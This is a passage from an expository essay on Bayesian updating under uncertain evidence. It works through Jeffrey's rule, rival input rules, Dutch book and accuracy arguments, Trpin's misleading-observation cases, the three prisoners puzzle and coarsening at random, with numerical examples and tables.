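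Gallow's rule still adds to Jeffrey's because it calculates the new probabilities from the pairs and the agent's earlier credences, so it is an input rule for anyone who already has the pairs. But Gallow deliberately takes no position on which pairs an experience supplies. Sabeen must already know how both kinds of lighting work to know that a red look is evidence of a red cube in normal lighting and of nothing in trick lighting.

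### Estimating the chance of an experience

After an experience, an agent following Konek's rule estimates how likely she was to have that experience in each way the world might be. She then multiplies her old credences by these estimates and rescales. With estimates of .9, .1, .5 and .5, the shopkeeper's new credences match the correct column of the table, so Konek's rule allows the lamp to undermine her belief.

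She makes the estimates after she has had the experience and can refer to it as "that one", so she doesn't need a description of it or an earlier credence that it would occur. She doesn't even have to do the calculation, as long as she updates as if she had.

Konek's rule can also correct a Jeffrey shift. A pathologist starts with probabilities of .5 for one kind of cancer, .25 for another and .25 for a benign tumour. Looking at cells under a microscope moves her to 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, which Jeffrey's rule alone would accept. Under Konek's rule, she should keep these figures if her experience was three times as probable given a benign tumour as given either cancer. But if she estimates its probability as .6 given the first cancer, .3 given the second and .9 given a benign tumour, she should move to 1/2, 1/8 and 3/8 instead.

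The estimates must be consistent with each other and with her beliefs about objective chances, but Konek otherwise leaves her free to choose them. The timing creates a risk, because someone who has just become convinced that a tumour is benign may well estimate that her experience was very probable if the tumour was benign. She could guard against this by checking her estimates against cases where she found out the answer.

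### Yablo's active conditioning

Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, gives up rigidity even when the agent becomes certain of something. Al and Betty each toss a fair coin, and an observer learns that at least one landed heads. Conditioning on this gives a probability of 1/3 that both did, which is right if the coins land behind a curtain and a sign announces that it isn't the case that neither landed heads. But suppose the observer sees one coin land heads on the left of the stage, can't tell whose it is, and doesn't see the other land. The probability should then be 1/2.

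In both versions she becomes certain that at least one coin landed heads. In the second, she also learns something about how that came to be true, which raises the probability of two heads given at least one from 1/3 to 1/2. Conditioning can't produce this change because it preserves the relative probabilities of the possibilities within the proposition learned.

Yablo's rule, active conditioning, takes an average over what the learning event might have presented to the observer:

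Q(H) = P(H|M₁)Q(M₁) + … + P(H|Mₙ)Q(Mₙ),

where each M is a hypothesis about everything that the event showed her. In the second version it showed her either Al's coin landing heads or Betty's, with probability 1/2 each. In either case the unseen coin has a 1/2 chance of heads, so the average is 1/2. The formula is Jeffrey's. What has changed is the partition, whose cells now concern what the observer saw and not just how the coins landed.

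A Bayesian can object that the observer should simply condition on "the coin on the left landed heads", which also gives 1/2. Yablo grants that adding the circumstances of learning to the evidence isn't definitively wrong, but he thinks a full description of them would usually be bafflingly complex, and that nobody could tell in advance what it implied. Jeffrey had earlier raised the same doubt about describing the exact quality of a look. The doubt has more force in dim light than in the coin example, where a short description is adequate.

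The same kind of partition works for the deceptive lamp. A look that is right nine times in ten is equivalent to one that responds to the colour 80% of the time and is otherwise a coin toss. Since the light is good with probability .9, the shopkeeper can give probability .72 to "this look showed me a green cloth" and .28 to "this look showed me nothing about the colour". The probability of green is then (1 × .72) + (.5 × .28) = .86. If she learns that the light is deceptive, she rules out the first possibility, and her probability of green returns to .5.

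Yablo mentions a familiar complaint that Jeffrey's rule treats observation as a black box that produces probabilities without explanation. He thinks a good rule should show how its probabilities are derived, and his rule does show how to get from .72 to .86. But he also accepts that people simply find themselves with probabilities about what they are seeing. The shopkeeper's .72 is correct only because it matches the reliability of her eyes and the frequency of deceptive lamps. If she had found herself with .95, active conditioning would have used that number instead.

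### The same credences and the same look

*The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* used a repeated glimpse to argue that an agent's old credences and her new experience don't together determine what she should believe. Adding propositions about the lighting to the partition doesn't remove this difficulty.

After one look, the shopkeeper's credences in the four combinations are .81, .09, .05 and .05. A customer who has never seen the cloth has the same four credences. He got them from stock records, which show that 90% of the cloths kept under good lamps are green, as are half of those kept under deceptive ones. Now both look at the cloth, and it looks green.

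The customer has new evidence, and with the likelihoods in the table, his credence in green rises from .86 to about .96. The shopkeeper is looking again, a moment later, at the same cloth under the same lamp, and if nothing has changed she should stay at about .86. They started with the same credences about the colour and the light and had the same kind of look, but the right responses differ because she had already looked and he had not. Her credences about the cloth and the lamp can't account for this difference, though a detailed enough memory of her first look could.

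### A trained skill

Jeffrey didn't think that a theory of probability had to supply an input rule. As Konek reports his view, training a person's brain to turn what she senses into sensible shifts in probability isn't a job for formal epistemology. A pathologist gets that training in her doctoral programme and in the laboratory, and the skill it gives her is specific to her field and goes far beyond what she has just by being rational. Jeffrey's rule applies once she has made the shift.

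This fits the way people acquire expertise. A pathologist doesn't derive her confidence from a list of likelihoods, but her teachers can compare her judgements with later test results. If about 80% of the tumours she calls 80% likely to be malignant turn out to be malignant, she has some reason to trust her shifts in confidence, even though she can't say what she noticed in the cells.

The philosopher David Christensen objected in 1992 that Jeffrey's answer leaves an important part of justification out of the theory. For example, whether a tingling arm should make someone fear a heart attack depends on what she believes about her health, the warning signs and her elbow. Christensen argued that background beliefs always affect what an experience supports, so a theory of rational belief ought to explain how.

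Undermining makes the objection harder to set aside, because good overall accuracy isn't enough. In the table, both ways of updating move the shopkeeper to .86 for green, and a record of how often she was right at .86 would be the same for each. They differ only in what she would believe if she learned that the light was deceptive. To train that part of the skill, she would need practice with deceptive lamps and someone to tell her afterwards which lamps were deceptive.

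## A long run of uncertain observations: what the arguments for Jeffrey's rule guarantee

A pathologist can compare her judgements with later test results, but many learners never find out whether they were right. Philosophers have offered two arguments that such a learner should still follow Jeffrey's rule. One is that if she breaks it, she will accept bets that are bound to lose money. The other is that she will adopt credences she should expect to be less accurate than others open to her. Neither argument guarantees that she will get closer to the truth. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, describes a scientist who follows the rule through forty uncertain observations, each favouring the truth, and ends up 99% confident of a falsehood.

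### Betting on a violet cloth

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable but that together are certain to lose her money. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone whose credences break the probability axioms is vulnerable to one. David Lewis extended the argument to people who plan to update their credences in some way other than conditioning.

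Suppose the shopkeeper gives her cloth a probability of .40 of being violet, and of .8 of selling if it is violet. Daylight will soon show her the colour. If she sees violet, she plans to lower her probability of a sale to .6, although conditioning would put it at .8. A bookmaker who knows her plan sells her two tickets beforehand:

- For $80, a ticket that pays $100 if the cloth is violet and sells, nothing if it is violet and doesn't sell, and refunds the $80 if it isn't violet.
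- For $4, a ticket that pays $10 if the cloth is violet.

She considers both prices fair, since (.32 × 100) + (.60 × 80) = 80 and .40 × 10 = 4. If the cloth turns out not to be violet, she gets her $80 back and has lost $4. If it is violet, the bookmaker offers her $60, which she now considers fair, for a new ticket that pays him $100 if the cloth sells. The two $100 payments cancel, so she has lost $20 by buying at $80 and selling at $60, and made $6 on the small ticket, a net loss of $14.

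In *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?*, Armendt (1980) adapted these bets to uncertain evidence. Suppose the shopkeeper only glimpses the cloth by candlelight, and her rule is to lower the probability of a sale given violet from .8 to .6 however the glimpse changes her credences about the colour. The bookmaker sells her the same two tickets. After the glimpse he pays her $60 for a third, which pays him $100 if the cloth is violet and sells, and refunds his $60 if it isn't violet. Someone must eventually establish the colour to settle the bets, but she doesn't need to be certain of it when she accepts them.

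| What happens | $80 ticket | $4 ticket | Ticket she sold for $60 | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violet, and it sells | +$20 | +$6 | −$40 | −$14 |
| Violet, and it doesn't sell | −$80 | +$6 | +$60 | −$14 |
| Not violet | $0 | −$4 | $0 | −$4 |

If her rule had raised the probability from .8 to .9, the bookmaker would have bought the first ticket and sold the third. He can't profit either way if she keeps the figure at .8. To be safe, she must therefore keep her probabilities given each colour the same. This condition is called rigidity, and together with the probability axioms it implies Jeffrey's rule. Trpin credits Brian Skyrms with proving the converse in 1987, that nobody can make a Dutch book of this kind against an agent who follows Jeffrey's rule.

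### What the bookmaker has to know

The bookmaker sold the $80 ticket because he knew that the shopkeeper would later value it at less. Skyrms (1993) stresses that coherence over time is a property of an agent's strategy for updating, and that one can't assess it from her credences on two days alone. If the shopkeeper had changed her mind overnight about how well violet cloth sells, without planning to, the bookmaker wouldn't have known which bets to offer.

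*Radical Probabilism* concludes that the argument requires rigidity only of agents who know how they are going to update. As an example of an agent who doesn't know, Demski describes someone who believes a famous mathematical conjecture is false and can't tell in advance what she would think if she saw a convincing proof of it. She would have to consider the proof carefully.

The agent and the bookmaker must also know which propositions the experience will directly affect. Armendt says it is enough if they can name a set that includes them. They can't simply include every proposition, because Jeffrey's rule has nothing left to calculate on the finest partition.

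A further assumption matters when the direction of the violation varies. Suppose the shopkeeper's probability of a sale given violet would fall after some glimpses and rise after others. The bookmaker would then have to sell her a ticket that is valid only if the cloth is violet *and* her new credences fall in the range where she lowers that probability. He can charge the same $80 only if she thinks her own future credences have no bearing on the sale once the colour is given. In Armendt's notation, writing PROB for her later credences and X for that range, the condition is

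prob[A | E & PROB(E) is in X] = prob(A | E).

This is often reasonable. If a coin is fair, the chance of heads on the tenth toss is 1/2, and it remains 1/2 if you also suppose that somebody will be only 25% confident that the coin is fair after nine tosses.

The deceptive lamp is an exception. If the cloth isn't green but the shopkeeper is going to end up .86 confident that it is, that suggests something is wrong with the light. Armendt's condition therefore fails, so his argument doesn't require her to make the rigid update on colour alone that kept the electrician's news from undermining her belief.

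### The accuracy argument

People who care about truth more than money may prefer an argument from accuracy. A popular measure of inaccuracy is squared error, or the Brier score, where lower scores are better. It is the sum, over all the possibilities, of the squared difference between the agent's credence and the truth, which is 1 for the actual possibility and 0 for the others. Credences of .70 for green, .25 for blue and .05 for violet score .155 if the cloth is green and 1.455 if it is violet.

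An agent who doesn't know the truth can use her credences to calculate the expected score of any credences she might adopt. A measure is strictly proper if every agent with coherent credences expects them to score better than any alternative. Squared error is strictly proper.

When an agent becomes certain of E, she discards the possibilities outside E and chooses the new credences with the lowest expected inaccuracy over those that remain, weighted by their old probabilities. Those weights are proportional to P(·|E). Because the inaccuracy measure is strictly proper, the best choice is P(·|E), which is what conditioning prescribes. Levinstein (2012), in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, observes that nearly any measure one might think reasonable gives the same result.

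In 2010 the philosophers Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew applied this approach to Jeffrey shifts in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*. A shift doesn't exclude any possibilities, so the agent weighs all of them by their old probabilities. Among the credences that give each cell its required new probability, she chooses those with the lowest expected inaccuracy. This method doesn't lead to Jeffrey's rule when inaccuracy is measured by squared error.

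Suppose an agent has credences of .1 and .3 in the two possibilities in a cell, and an experience raises her credence in the cell from .4 to .6. Jeffrey's rule multiplies both credences by 1.5, giving .15 and .45. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule adds .1 to each, giving .2 and .4. If the rest of her credence, which falls from .6 to .4, belongs to a single possibility, then the expected squared error, calculated from her old credences, is .605 for Jeffrey's rule and .600 for Leitgeb and Pettigrew's.

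In general, when a cell E with n possibilities gets a new probability q, the rival rule adds the same amount to each:

Q(w) = P(w) + [q − P(E)]/n.

If adding the same constant would make some credence negative, the rule sets that credence to zero and finds a different constant for the others. The additions are equal because minimising expected squared error means keeping the new credences as close as possible to the old ones in straight-line distance.

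Leitgeb and Pettigrew accepted the rule their argument led to. They had argued in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism I* that only quadratic measures, the family that includes squared error, avoid certain dilemmas for an agent who wants to be accurate. They also thought it an advantage that their rule can raise a credence from zero, which Jeffrey's can't do. Their rule doesn't reduce to conditioning when a cell's probability rises to 1, but they argued that it shouldn't, because a shift leaves the other possibilities open even when it makes them maximally improbable.

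### Ghosts and red cars

Levinstein's main objection is that the rival rule changes beliefs that have nothing to do with the evidence. In the example, you are about .95 confident that a car behind a door is blue, and you think the only other possibility is that it is red. You also give probability .0005 to the existence of ghosts, which you consider unrelated to the car's colour. The door opens, and in fairly good light you become .99 confident that the car is red.

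| Possibility | Before | Jeffrey's rule | The rival rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue car, ghosts | .000476 | .000005 | 0 |
| Blue car, no ghosts | .95 | .009995 | .01 |
| Red car, ghosts | .000025 | .000495 | .470 |
| Red car, no ghosts | .0495 | .9895 | .520 |

Jeffrey's rule leaves your opinion of ghosts unchanged, but the rival rule makes you 47% confident that they exist, because it adds .47 to both of the red possibilities regardless of how improbable one of them was. If you had become certain that the car was red and conditioned on that, your credence in ghosts would have stayed at .0005.

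The rival rule's result also depends on how finely you divide the possibilities. If you had split "red car, no ghosts" into ten possibilities, using details that don't interest you, the rule would have raised the probability of ghosts only to about .09. It is hard to see why such details should affect that probability.

The rule can even move a credence in the opposite direction from the evidence. In another of Levinstein's cases, a voter gives the president a .43 chance of re-election, but only .25 if unemployment rises. She then becomes .98 confident that unemployment will rise, and the rule raises her credence in re-election to .44.

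One could rescue Jeffrey's rule by requiring the new credences to satisfy rigidity as well. But rigidity and the new cell probabilities already determine every other credence, so accuracy would have nothing left to do. Levinstein also thinks that an agent who wants to be accurate shouldn't give up expected accuracy just to preserve her old conditional probabilities. He rejects squared error instead, and recommends the logarithmic score, −ln Q(w), where w is the actual possibility. For a cell with old credences a and b and a new total of q, this means choosing x to minimise

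−a ln x − b ln(q − x),

and the minimum comes where x and q − x are in the ratio of a to b. The old ratios within the cell survive, so this is Jeffrey's rule. For the cell with .1 and .3, it gives .15 and .45.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy*, concedes the problem with squared error but also explains a drawback of the logarithmic score. The score depends only on the credence in the true possibility, so somebody who gave credence 1 to every possibility would get a perfect score. An advocate of accuracy therefore can't use it to show that credences should obey the probability axioms. Pettigrew proposed an "enhanced" version, in which the penalty is −ln x + x for a credence of x in a truth and x for a credence of x in a falsehood. This version penalises excessive credences, supports the axioms and yields Jeffrey's rule.

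The enhanced score works if one scores only an agent's credences in the individual possibilities. A week later, in *Update on updating* (2020), Pettigrew considered scoring the agent's credences in every proposition, including ones like "green or blue". With three possibilities, every strictly proper score then leads to the same update, which isn't conditioning. If an agent has credences of .1, .3 and .6 and must give the third possibility zero, the method divides the lost .6 equally between the other two. She moves to .4 and .6, whereas conditioning gives .25 and .75.

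Unlike the method that yielded conditioning above, this one still counts inaccuracy in the possibility that the agent has excluded. So there is an accuracy argument for Jeffrey's rule, but it depends on choices about what to score and which possibilities to count that a sceptic could make differently. Lewis and Fallis object more broadly that it is too strong to say accuracy has vindicated both the probability axioms and conditioning.

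### Forty looks at a bacterial sample

Trpin's scientist, Freya, knows that her sample contains one of two strains of bacteria. Every part of a strain B sample has a biochemical characteristic that each part of a strain A sample has with probability .75, independently of the other parts. She initially thinks the strains equally likely, and the sample is in fact strain B. She inspects forty different parts with an imperfect instrument, and each time she ends up .7 confident that the characteristic is present.

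Before the first inspection, her probability for the characteristic is (.5 × .75) + (.5 × 1) = .875. The probability of strain A is .375/.875, or .43, if the characteristic is present and 1 if it is absent. Jeffrey's rule therefore gives strain A a probability of (.43 × .7) + (1 × .3) = .6. Trpin reports how her opinion changes after that, and the last column is calculated from his figures.

| Inspections | Strain A (false) | Strain B (true) | Chance that the next part has the characteristic |
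|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | .50 | .875 |
| 1 | .60 | .40 | .85 |
| 5 | .80 | .20 | .80 |
| 10 | .89 | .11 | .78 |
| 20 | .96 | .04 | .76 |
| 40 | .99 | .01 | .75 |

Trpin calls this evidence non-misleading because the characteristic is present whenever Freya is more confident that it is present than that it is absent. Rigidity also holds, because the strain affects the instrument only through the characteristic.

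Her prior hardly matters, since even if she starts out .99 confident of the true strain, two inspections reduce this to .53. Trpin proves that Jeffrey's rule favours the hypothesis on which the evidence is least probable whenever the agent's new probability for the evidence is no higher than its probability on that hypothesis. Here her new probability of .7 is below both .75 and 1, so strain A becomes more probable with every inspection.

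If Freya had the same confidence in the characteristic at every inspection, somewhere between .75 and 1, her credences would approach the mixture of strains that predicts that figure. If she were always .9 confident, for example, her credence in strain B would approach .6. Strain B ends up more likely than not only if she is more than .875 confident at each inspection, and its probability approaches 1 only if her confidence in the characteristic does too.

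Real scientists consider more than two hypotheses and aren't equally confident every time. Trpin's other cases address this. In one there are four strains, in which the characteristic has probabilities of .9, .95, .97 and 1. Freya starts with credences of .01, .01, .28 and .70 in them, and she is .9 confident at each inspection. The fourth strain, which she considers most probable, is the true one. Yet after 27 inspections she is more than .5 confident of the first strain, which she had thought exceptional, and after 177 she is more than .9 confident of it.

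In another case, five strains give the characteristic probabilities of 0, .25, .5, .75 and 1. The characteristic is always present, and her confidence that it is present alternates between .9 and .6. After 250 inspections she is .991 confident of the false strain with probability .75, the average of .9 and .6. In 1,000 simulations where Trpin instead let her confidence in the characteristic vary at random between .7 and .8, her confidence in the same strain still passed .99, after an average of 6,853 inspections. More generally, if her confidence in the characteristic keeps varying, the rule tends to favour a hypothesis that gives the characteristic a probability equal to her average confidence.

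### Was Freya's evidence misleading?

Freya's probability for the characteristic fell from .875 before her first look to .7 afterwards. Her odds fell from 7:1 to 7:3, so the look counted against the characteristic by a factor of three. A defender of Jeffrey's rule can say that this evidence was misleading, and that anyone who keeps getting misleading evidence will reach false conclusions.

Trpin discusses the objection using an example in which a friend rolls a die that has either six blue faces or four blue and two red. The die always lands blue, and in dim light you are .7 confident of blue each time. He replies that evidence can be misleading relative to your expectations without being misleading about the die, and that the rule gives too much weight to how confident you happen to be. He adds that the result can be poor even when every look moves you in the right direction. If you start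 with a probability of .01 for the all-blue die, repeated looks raise that probability, but never above .1.

The second reply is less damaging than it sounds. If your probability for the all-blue die is .1, you already expect blue with probability .7, so a look that leaves you at .7 has given you no evidence. We still need an explanation of why a genuine look at a blue face should always leave you at .7, whatever you expected to see.

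Trpin's other suggested answer is that it shouldn't. He imagines three people who see a die so dimly that it might equally be red or blue. One was nearly certain that all its faces were red, another that they were all blue, and the third that half were red. Surely the first two should keep their opinions and not both move to .5. Trpin finds this promising but worries that it makes the rule too flexible. An agent could ignore any observation whose consequences she disliked, and if strong prior opinions were enough to justify this, somebody .99 confident of a falsehood might never correct it. He also mentions rules that give extra weight to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence, but an agent who used one would be open to Dutch books.

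Treating the look as a likelihood ratio removes much of this flexibility. A look that fits red and blue equally has a ratio of 1:1 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If Freya's 70% means that her instrument's signal is 7/3 times as probable when the characteristic is present, her first look should raise the characteristic's probability from .875 to .94. With .94 as its input, Jeffrey's rule then lowers the probability of strain A from .50 to .46. If the instrument's errors are independent from part to part, she will be about .998 confident of the true strain after forty such looks. If they aren't, repeated looks add less, as Garber's glimpses showed. Freya therefore reached a false conclusion because of her inputs of .70, not because of Jeffrey's rule.

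### Whether any of this constrains the shift

The bookmaker wins the same $14 or $4 whatever the shopkeeper's new probability for violet is, whether the glimpse lowers it to .05 or wishful thinking raises it to .70. In both cases she can protect herself by keeping her probability of a sale given violet at .8, and nothing in the argument requires her to reconsider the .70.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew say explicitly that their theory cannot justify the new cell probabilities, which they regard as subjective or "extralogical". Their method couldn't supply them either. If the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, an agent who calculates expected accuracy with her old credences will always find that those credences score highest, so without an outside constraint she would do best to keep them.

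Betting arguments restrict what an agent can predict about her own shifts. If Freya knew that her first look would leave her at .70 whatever she saw, a bookmaker could sell her a $100 bet on the characteristic for $87.50 and buy it back for $70. Skyrms's guarantee can't protect an agent who foresees her shifts in this way. But this restricts her expectations before she looks and doesn't settle what she should conclude from a particular look.

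*Radical Probabilism* describes another requirement, that an agent's credences eventually settle down. If her credence in a proposition keeps crossing some value for ever, a bookmaker can repeatedly sell her a bet when it is on one side and charge her a small fee to cancel the bet when it is on the other. Conditioning can fail to meet this requirement when the truth isn't among the agent's hypotheses. For example, if she considers only that a coin favours heads or that it favours tails to the same degree, and the coin is fair, her credences will swing back and forth indefinitely. Freya's credences meet the requirement, since they settle near 1 for strain A.

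## Three prisoners and a warder: how the evidence was selected

Freya reached a false conclusion from uncertain inputs. An agent can also end up with the wrong credences after becoming certain of a true fact, if she ignores how she came to learn it.

The standard example is the puzzle of the three prisoners. One of A, B and C will go free tomorrow, and A gives each of them a probability of 1/3. The warder knows who will go free and never lies. A asks him to name one of the other two who will not go free, arguing that the answer would reveal nothing about A's own fate, since at least one of them must stay. The warder says that B will not go free. If A conditions on B not going free, his probability of going free himself rises to 1/2.

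Jeffrey retold the story in 1992 and thought it silly of A to cheer up. If the warder had named C, the same reasoning would have raised A's chance to 1/2, so A could have cheered himself up without asking. A also fails Huttegger's test, because his old credence of 1/3 can't be an average of two possible new credences that both equal 1/2. Before the warder speaks, a bookmaker could pay A $33.33 for a bet that pays $100 if A is released, then sell it back to him for $50 afterwards, whichever name A hears.

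### The warder's habits

If C is going free, the warder has to name B. If A is going free, the warder can name either B or C. Let r be the probability that he then names B. By Bayes' theorem,

P(A goes free | the warder names B) = (r × 1/3) / (r × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3) = r/(1 + r).

| The warder's habit when A is going free | r | A's chance if he names B | A's chance if he names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never names B | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
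| Tosses a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always names B | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Conditioning on "B will not go free" gives a probability of 1/2 whatever r is. That is correct only if the warder names B whenever he truthfully can.

Imagine 600 prisons like this one, where the warder tosses a coin if he could name either B or C. A goes free in 200 of them, and the warder names B in 100 of those and C in the other 100. C goes free in another 200, and there the warder always names B. So B stays in prison in 400 cases, and A goes free in half of these. But the warder *names* B in only 300 cases, and A goes free in a third of them. A has learned both that B will stay and that the warder said so, which are different propositions.

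Jeffrey's two conditions for conditioning explain the mistake. A is now certain that B will stay, but A's probability of going free given that fact fell from 1/2 to 1/3, so rigidity fails. A needs a likelihood ratio for the warder's statement, as the homeowner did for her neighbour's call. The ratio for A going free against C going free is r to 1.

The better-known Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host opens another door to reveal a goat, then offers to let her switch to the remaining door. The usual answer is that switching wins with probability 2/3. *Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* points out that the usual statement of the problem describes only what the host did on one occasion, which many different habits could have produced. The usual answer assumes that he always opens a losing door that she didn't pick, and that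 he chooses at random, with equal probability, when there are two. If he offered a switch only to contestants who had already picked the car, she would see the same thing, but switching would always lose.

### Shafer's protocols

Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, restates his 1985 argument that conditioning on E is legitimate only under a protocol that singled out E as one of the things the agent might learn. Such a protocol is a tree that starts from what the agent knows now and branches at each step into everything she might learn next. Only a point in the tree can represent what she has learned. If she will receive three yes-or-no answers, there are 8 possible sequences of answers and 256 sets of sequences. The tree has only 15 points, including the start and the endpoints, so she will never have occasion to condition on most of the 256 sets.

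Shafer thinks the betting arguments for conditioning also depend on a protocol. A's conditional probability of 1/2 sets a fair price of $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if he goes free and refunds his money if B goes free. But the bet stands in all 400 cases where B stays in prison, including the 100 where A goes free and the warder names C. So A can't use the ticket's price to decide what to pay for a bet on his release once the warder has named B.

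Bayesians often reply that an agent should condition on everything she has learned, including the fact that she learned it. Shafer answers that this already requires a protocol, and that leaving the protocol implicit is deceptive. He says that asking for a probability model of the whole learning process makes it obvious that the agent often can't provide one. For example, a real warder might have refused to answer, changed the subject or winked. Shafer concludes that updating rules are only one limited set of tools, and that people also need methods for evaluating evidence they didn't anticipate.

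He is right that few people could draw the tree, but A needs only r to respond to the answer he got. A can estimate r after the warder has spoken, much as Konek lets an agent estimate the probability of an experience she has just had. Estimating r is easier than drawing the whole tree, but it still requires knowledge of the warder that A could not get by updating on "B will not go free".

### Coarsening at random

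*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2003) works out when an agent can safely ignore the source's habits. It compares a naive space, which contains only the possible states of the world, with a sophisticated space, which pairs each state with what the agent might observe. By their standard, an update in the naive space is correct if it agrees with conditioning in the sophisticated space. Diaconis and Zabell had asked whether *some* larger space could reproduce an update, whereas Grünwald and Halpern start from a fixed one, which in this case describes how the warder actually behaves.

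Suppose a truthful message tells the agent that the state of the world lies in a set U. Conditioning on U is correct if and only if

P(message U | w) is the same for every possible state w in U.

When this holds, learning the message multiplies the credence in every state in U by the same number, so the ratios between those credences don't change. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. The message describes the state only coarsely, and it is equally probable whichever state in U is the true one.

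"B will not go free" leaves two possibilities: A goes free or C does. The warder says it with probability r if A is going free and with probability 1 if C is, so the condition holds only if r = 1. For "C will not go free", it holds only if r = 0. Whatever the value of r, A will therefore get the wrong probability after at least one of the two answers if he conditions only on the fact he is told.

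Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed to hold only when no two of the possible messages could both be true. With two possible messages that overlap, it can't hold for both unless the probability that both are true is 0 or 1. Three overlapping messages allow a few more exceptions, and one of them applies to the prisoners. Suppose the warder draws one of the three prisoners' names at random. If that prisoner is going free, he puts the name back and draws again. Otherwise he announces it, even if it is A's. If he then announces that B will not go free, A's chance of going free really is 1/2.

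They also prove that every case of coarsening at random could come from a procedure in which someone picks a question at random, without regard to the truth, and reports the answer. He may discard an answer and start again, provided the probability of discarding is the same in every possible state. The warder who is willing to announce A's name discards a draw with probability 1/3 whoever is going free. A tactful warder, who also discards A's name, discards a draw with probability 1/3 if A is going free and 2/3 if B or C is, and A's chance after hearing B's name is 1/3 again. So the right response to the same true sentence depends on whether the warder would have been willing to name A.

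A could also have asked, "Will B go free?" The only possible answers, yes and no, can't both be true, and a truthful no would raise A's chance of going free to 1/2.

Medical researchers often have to assume coarsening at random without being able to check it. In a drug trial, some patients drop out before anyone measures the drug's effect on them. The simplest assumption is that the drug would have affected them as it did the patients who stayed. Grünwald and Halpern report a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that observations alone cannot refute this assumption when there are finitely many possible observations. They also mention a real trial in which physicians judged that the effect on the dropouts was very different.

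### A half-heard name

Jeffrey's rule might seem to help A, since it would stop him from treating the message as more certain than it is. Suppose the warder mumbles through a thick door, and A ends up .8 confident that he said B's name and .2 confident that he said C's. If the mumble depends only on which name the warder spoke, rigidity holds for the partition of names, and Jeffrey's rule gives

Q(A goes free) = .8 × r/(1 + r) + .2 × (1 − r)/(2 − r).

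This is correct, but it still contains r. A's uncertainty about what the warder said is separate from his uncertainty about why the warder would have chosen to say it.

He might try to avoid using r by shifting his credences directly on whether B will go free. Suppose he gives this the right new probability, the one he would have calculated if he had known r. Jeffrey's rule then divides the remaining probability equally between A and C, because they were equally probable before.

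| r | Correct chance if A clearly hears "B" | Correct chance if A is .8 sure he heard "B" | Chance after shifting only on whether B goes free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | .10 | .45 |
| 1/2 | .33 | .33 | .43 |
| 1 | .50 | .40 | .40 |

At r = 0 the last column is wrong by .35, although the input to Jeffrey's rule was accurate and properly uncertain.

Grünwald and Halpern's general condition is that an observation that provides new probabilities for the cells of a partition justifies Jeffrey's rule if and only if, within each cell, the observation is equally probable in every state. Konek uses the same test for whether a partition is fine enough. The mumble fails this test when r is below 1, because the cell in which B stays contains both the state where A goes free and the state where C does, and the mumble was more probable in the second state.

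This requirement is even harder to meet than ordinary coarsening at random. But if every possible observation concerns the same partition, there are always some sets of probabilities for which Jeffrey's rule is correct after each observation.

### Minimising relative entropy

Some messages give probabilities for claims that don't form a partition, and Jeffrey's rule then doesn't apply. A popular alternative is to adopt the credences Q that satisfy the message while staying as close as possible to the old credences P. The measure of closeness is relative entropy, the sum over all states w of

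Q(w) × log[Q(w)/P(w)].

When a message does give probabilities for a partition, this method agrees with Jeffrey's rule. Some of the method's advocates have argued that it is the only reasonable way to update.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen published a troubling example in 1981. Judy Benjamin, a soldier, is lost in a region divided into Red and Blue territory, each of which contains a headquarters area and a second area. She gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. Her headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area. If she updates by minimising relative entropy, her probability of being in Blue territory rises from .50 to about .53. Any odds other than 1 to 1 would also raise it. She could therefore predict, before turning on the radio, that a message with uneven odds would make Blue more probable. Seidenfeld proved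 that no sophisticated space makes this update agree with conditioning.

Grünwald and Halpern found that the trouble starts with much simpler messages. In the example of the silk or wool cloth from the shopkeeper's drawer, silk and green each began at .50, and raising silk to .60 raised green to .52. A message that gives silk .60 and green .52 causes no difficulty, because a Jeffrey shift on silk satisfies both parts. But suppose two messages are possible, each giving a probability for silk and one for green, and at least one of them doesn't reduce to a Jeffrey shift in this way. Then minimising relative entropy can't be correct after both, however the source chooses which to send. Almost no pair of probabilities reduces to a Jeffrey shift. The method comes close to the right answer when the message reports the average of a large number of outcomes, and it has many successful applications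 there.

### When A doesn't know the warder

If A has a probability for each possible value of r, he can use the average value in the formula. For instance, if he thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is 1/2 and his chance stays at 1/3.

A may prefer to admit that he has no idea what r is. His chance of going free is then exactly 1/3 before the warder speaks and anywhere from 0 to 1/2 afterwards, whichever name he hears. Statisticians call this dilation. Gong and Meng (2017), whose paper *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* prompted Shafer's comment, observe that an agent with such imprecise probabilities must choose among updating rules that often give incompatible results. If A keeps every value of r, he gets the range from 0 to 1/2. If he keeps only the value that made the warder's answer most probable, he gets r = 1 and a chance of exactly 1/2.

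*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) treats the problem as a game against a bookmaker who picks the true probabilities from the set the agent allows. The agent tries to minimize her worst expected loss. The paper considers two games, which differ in what the bookmaker knows when he picks. Suppose A has to announce a credence in his own release and receives a penalty equal to its squared error. If the bookmaker picks r before the warder answers, A should announce 1/3 whatever the warder says, which limits his expected penalty to 2/9. If the bookmaker can pick after the answer, A should announce 1/2, for a penalty of 1/4. So even a cautious rule for coping with an unknown protocol depends on assumptions about who chooses what, and when.

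### A source with something to sell

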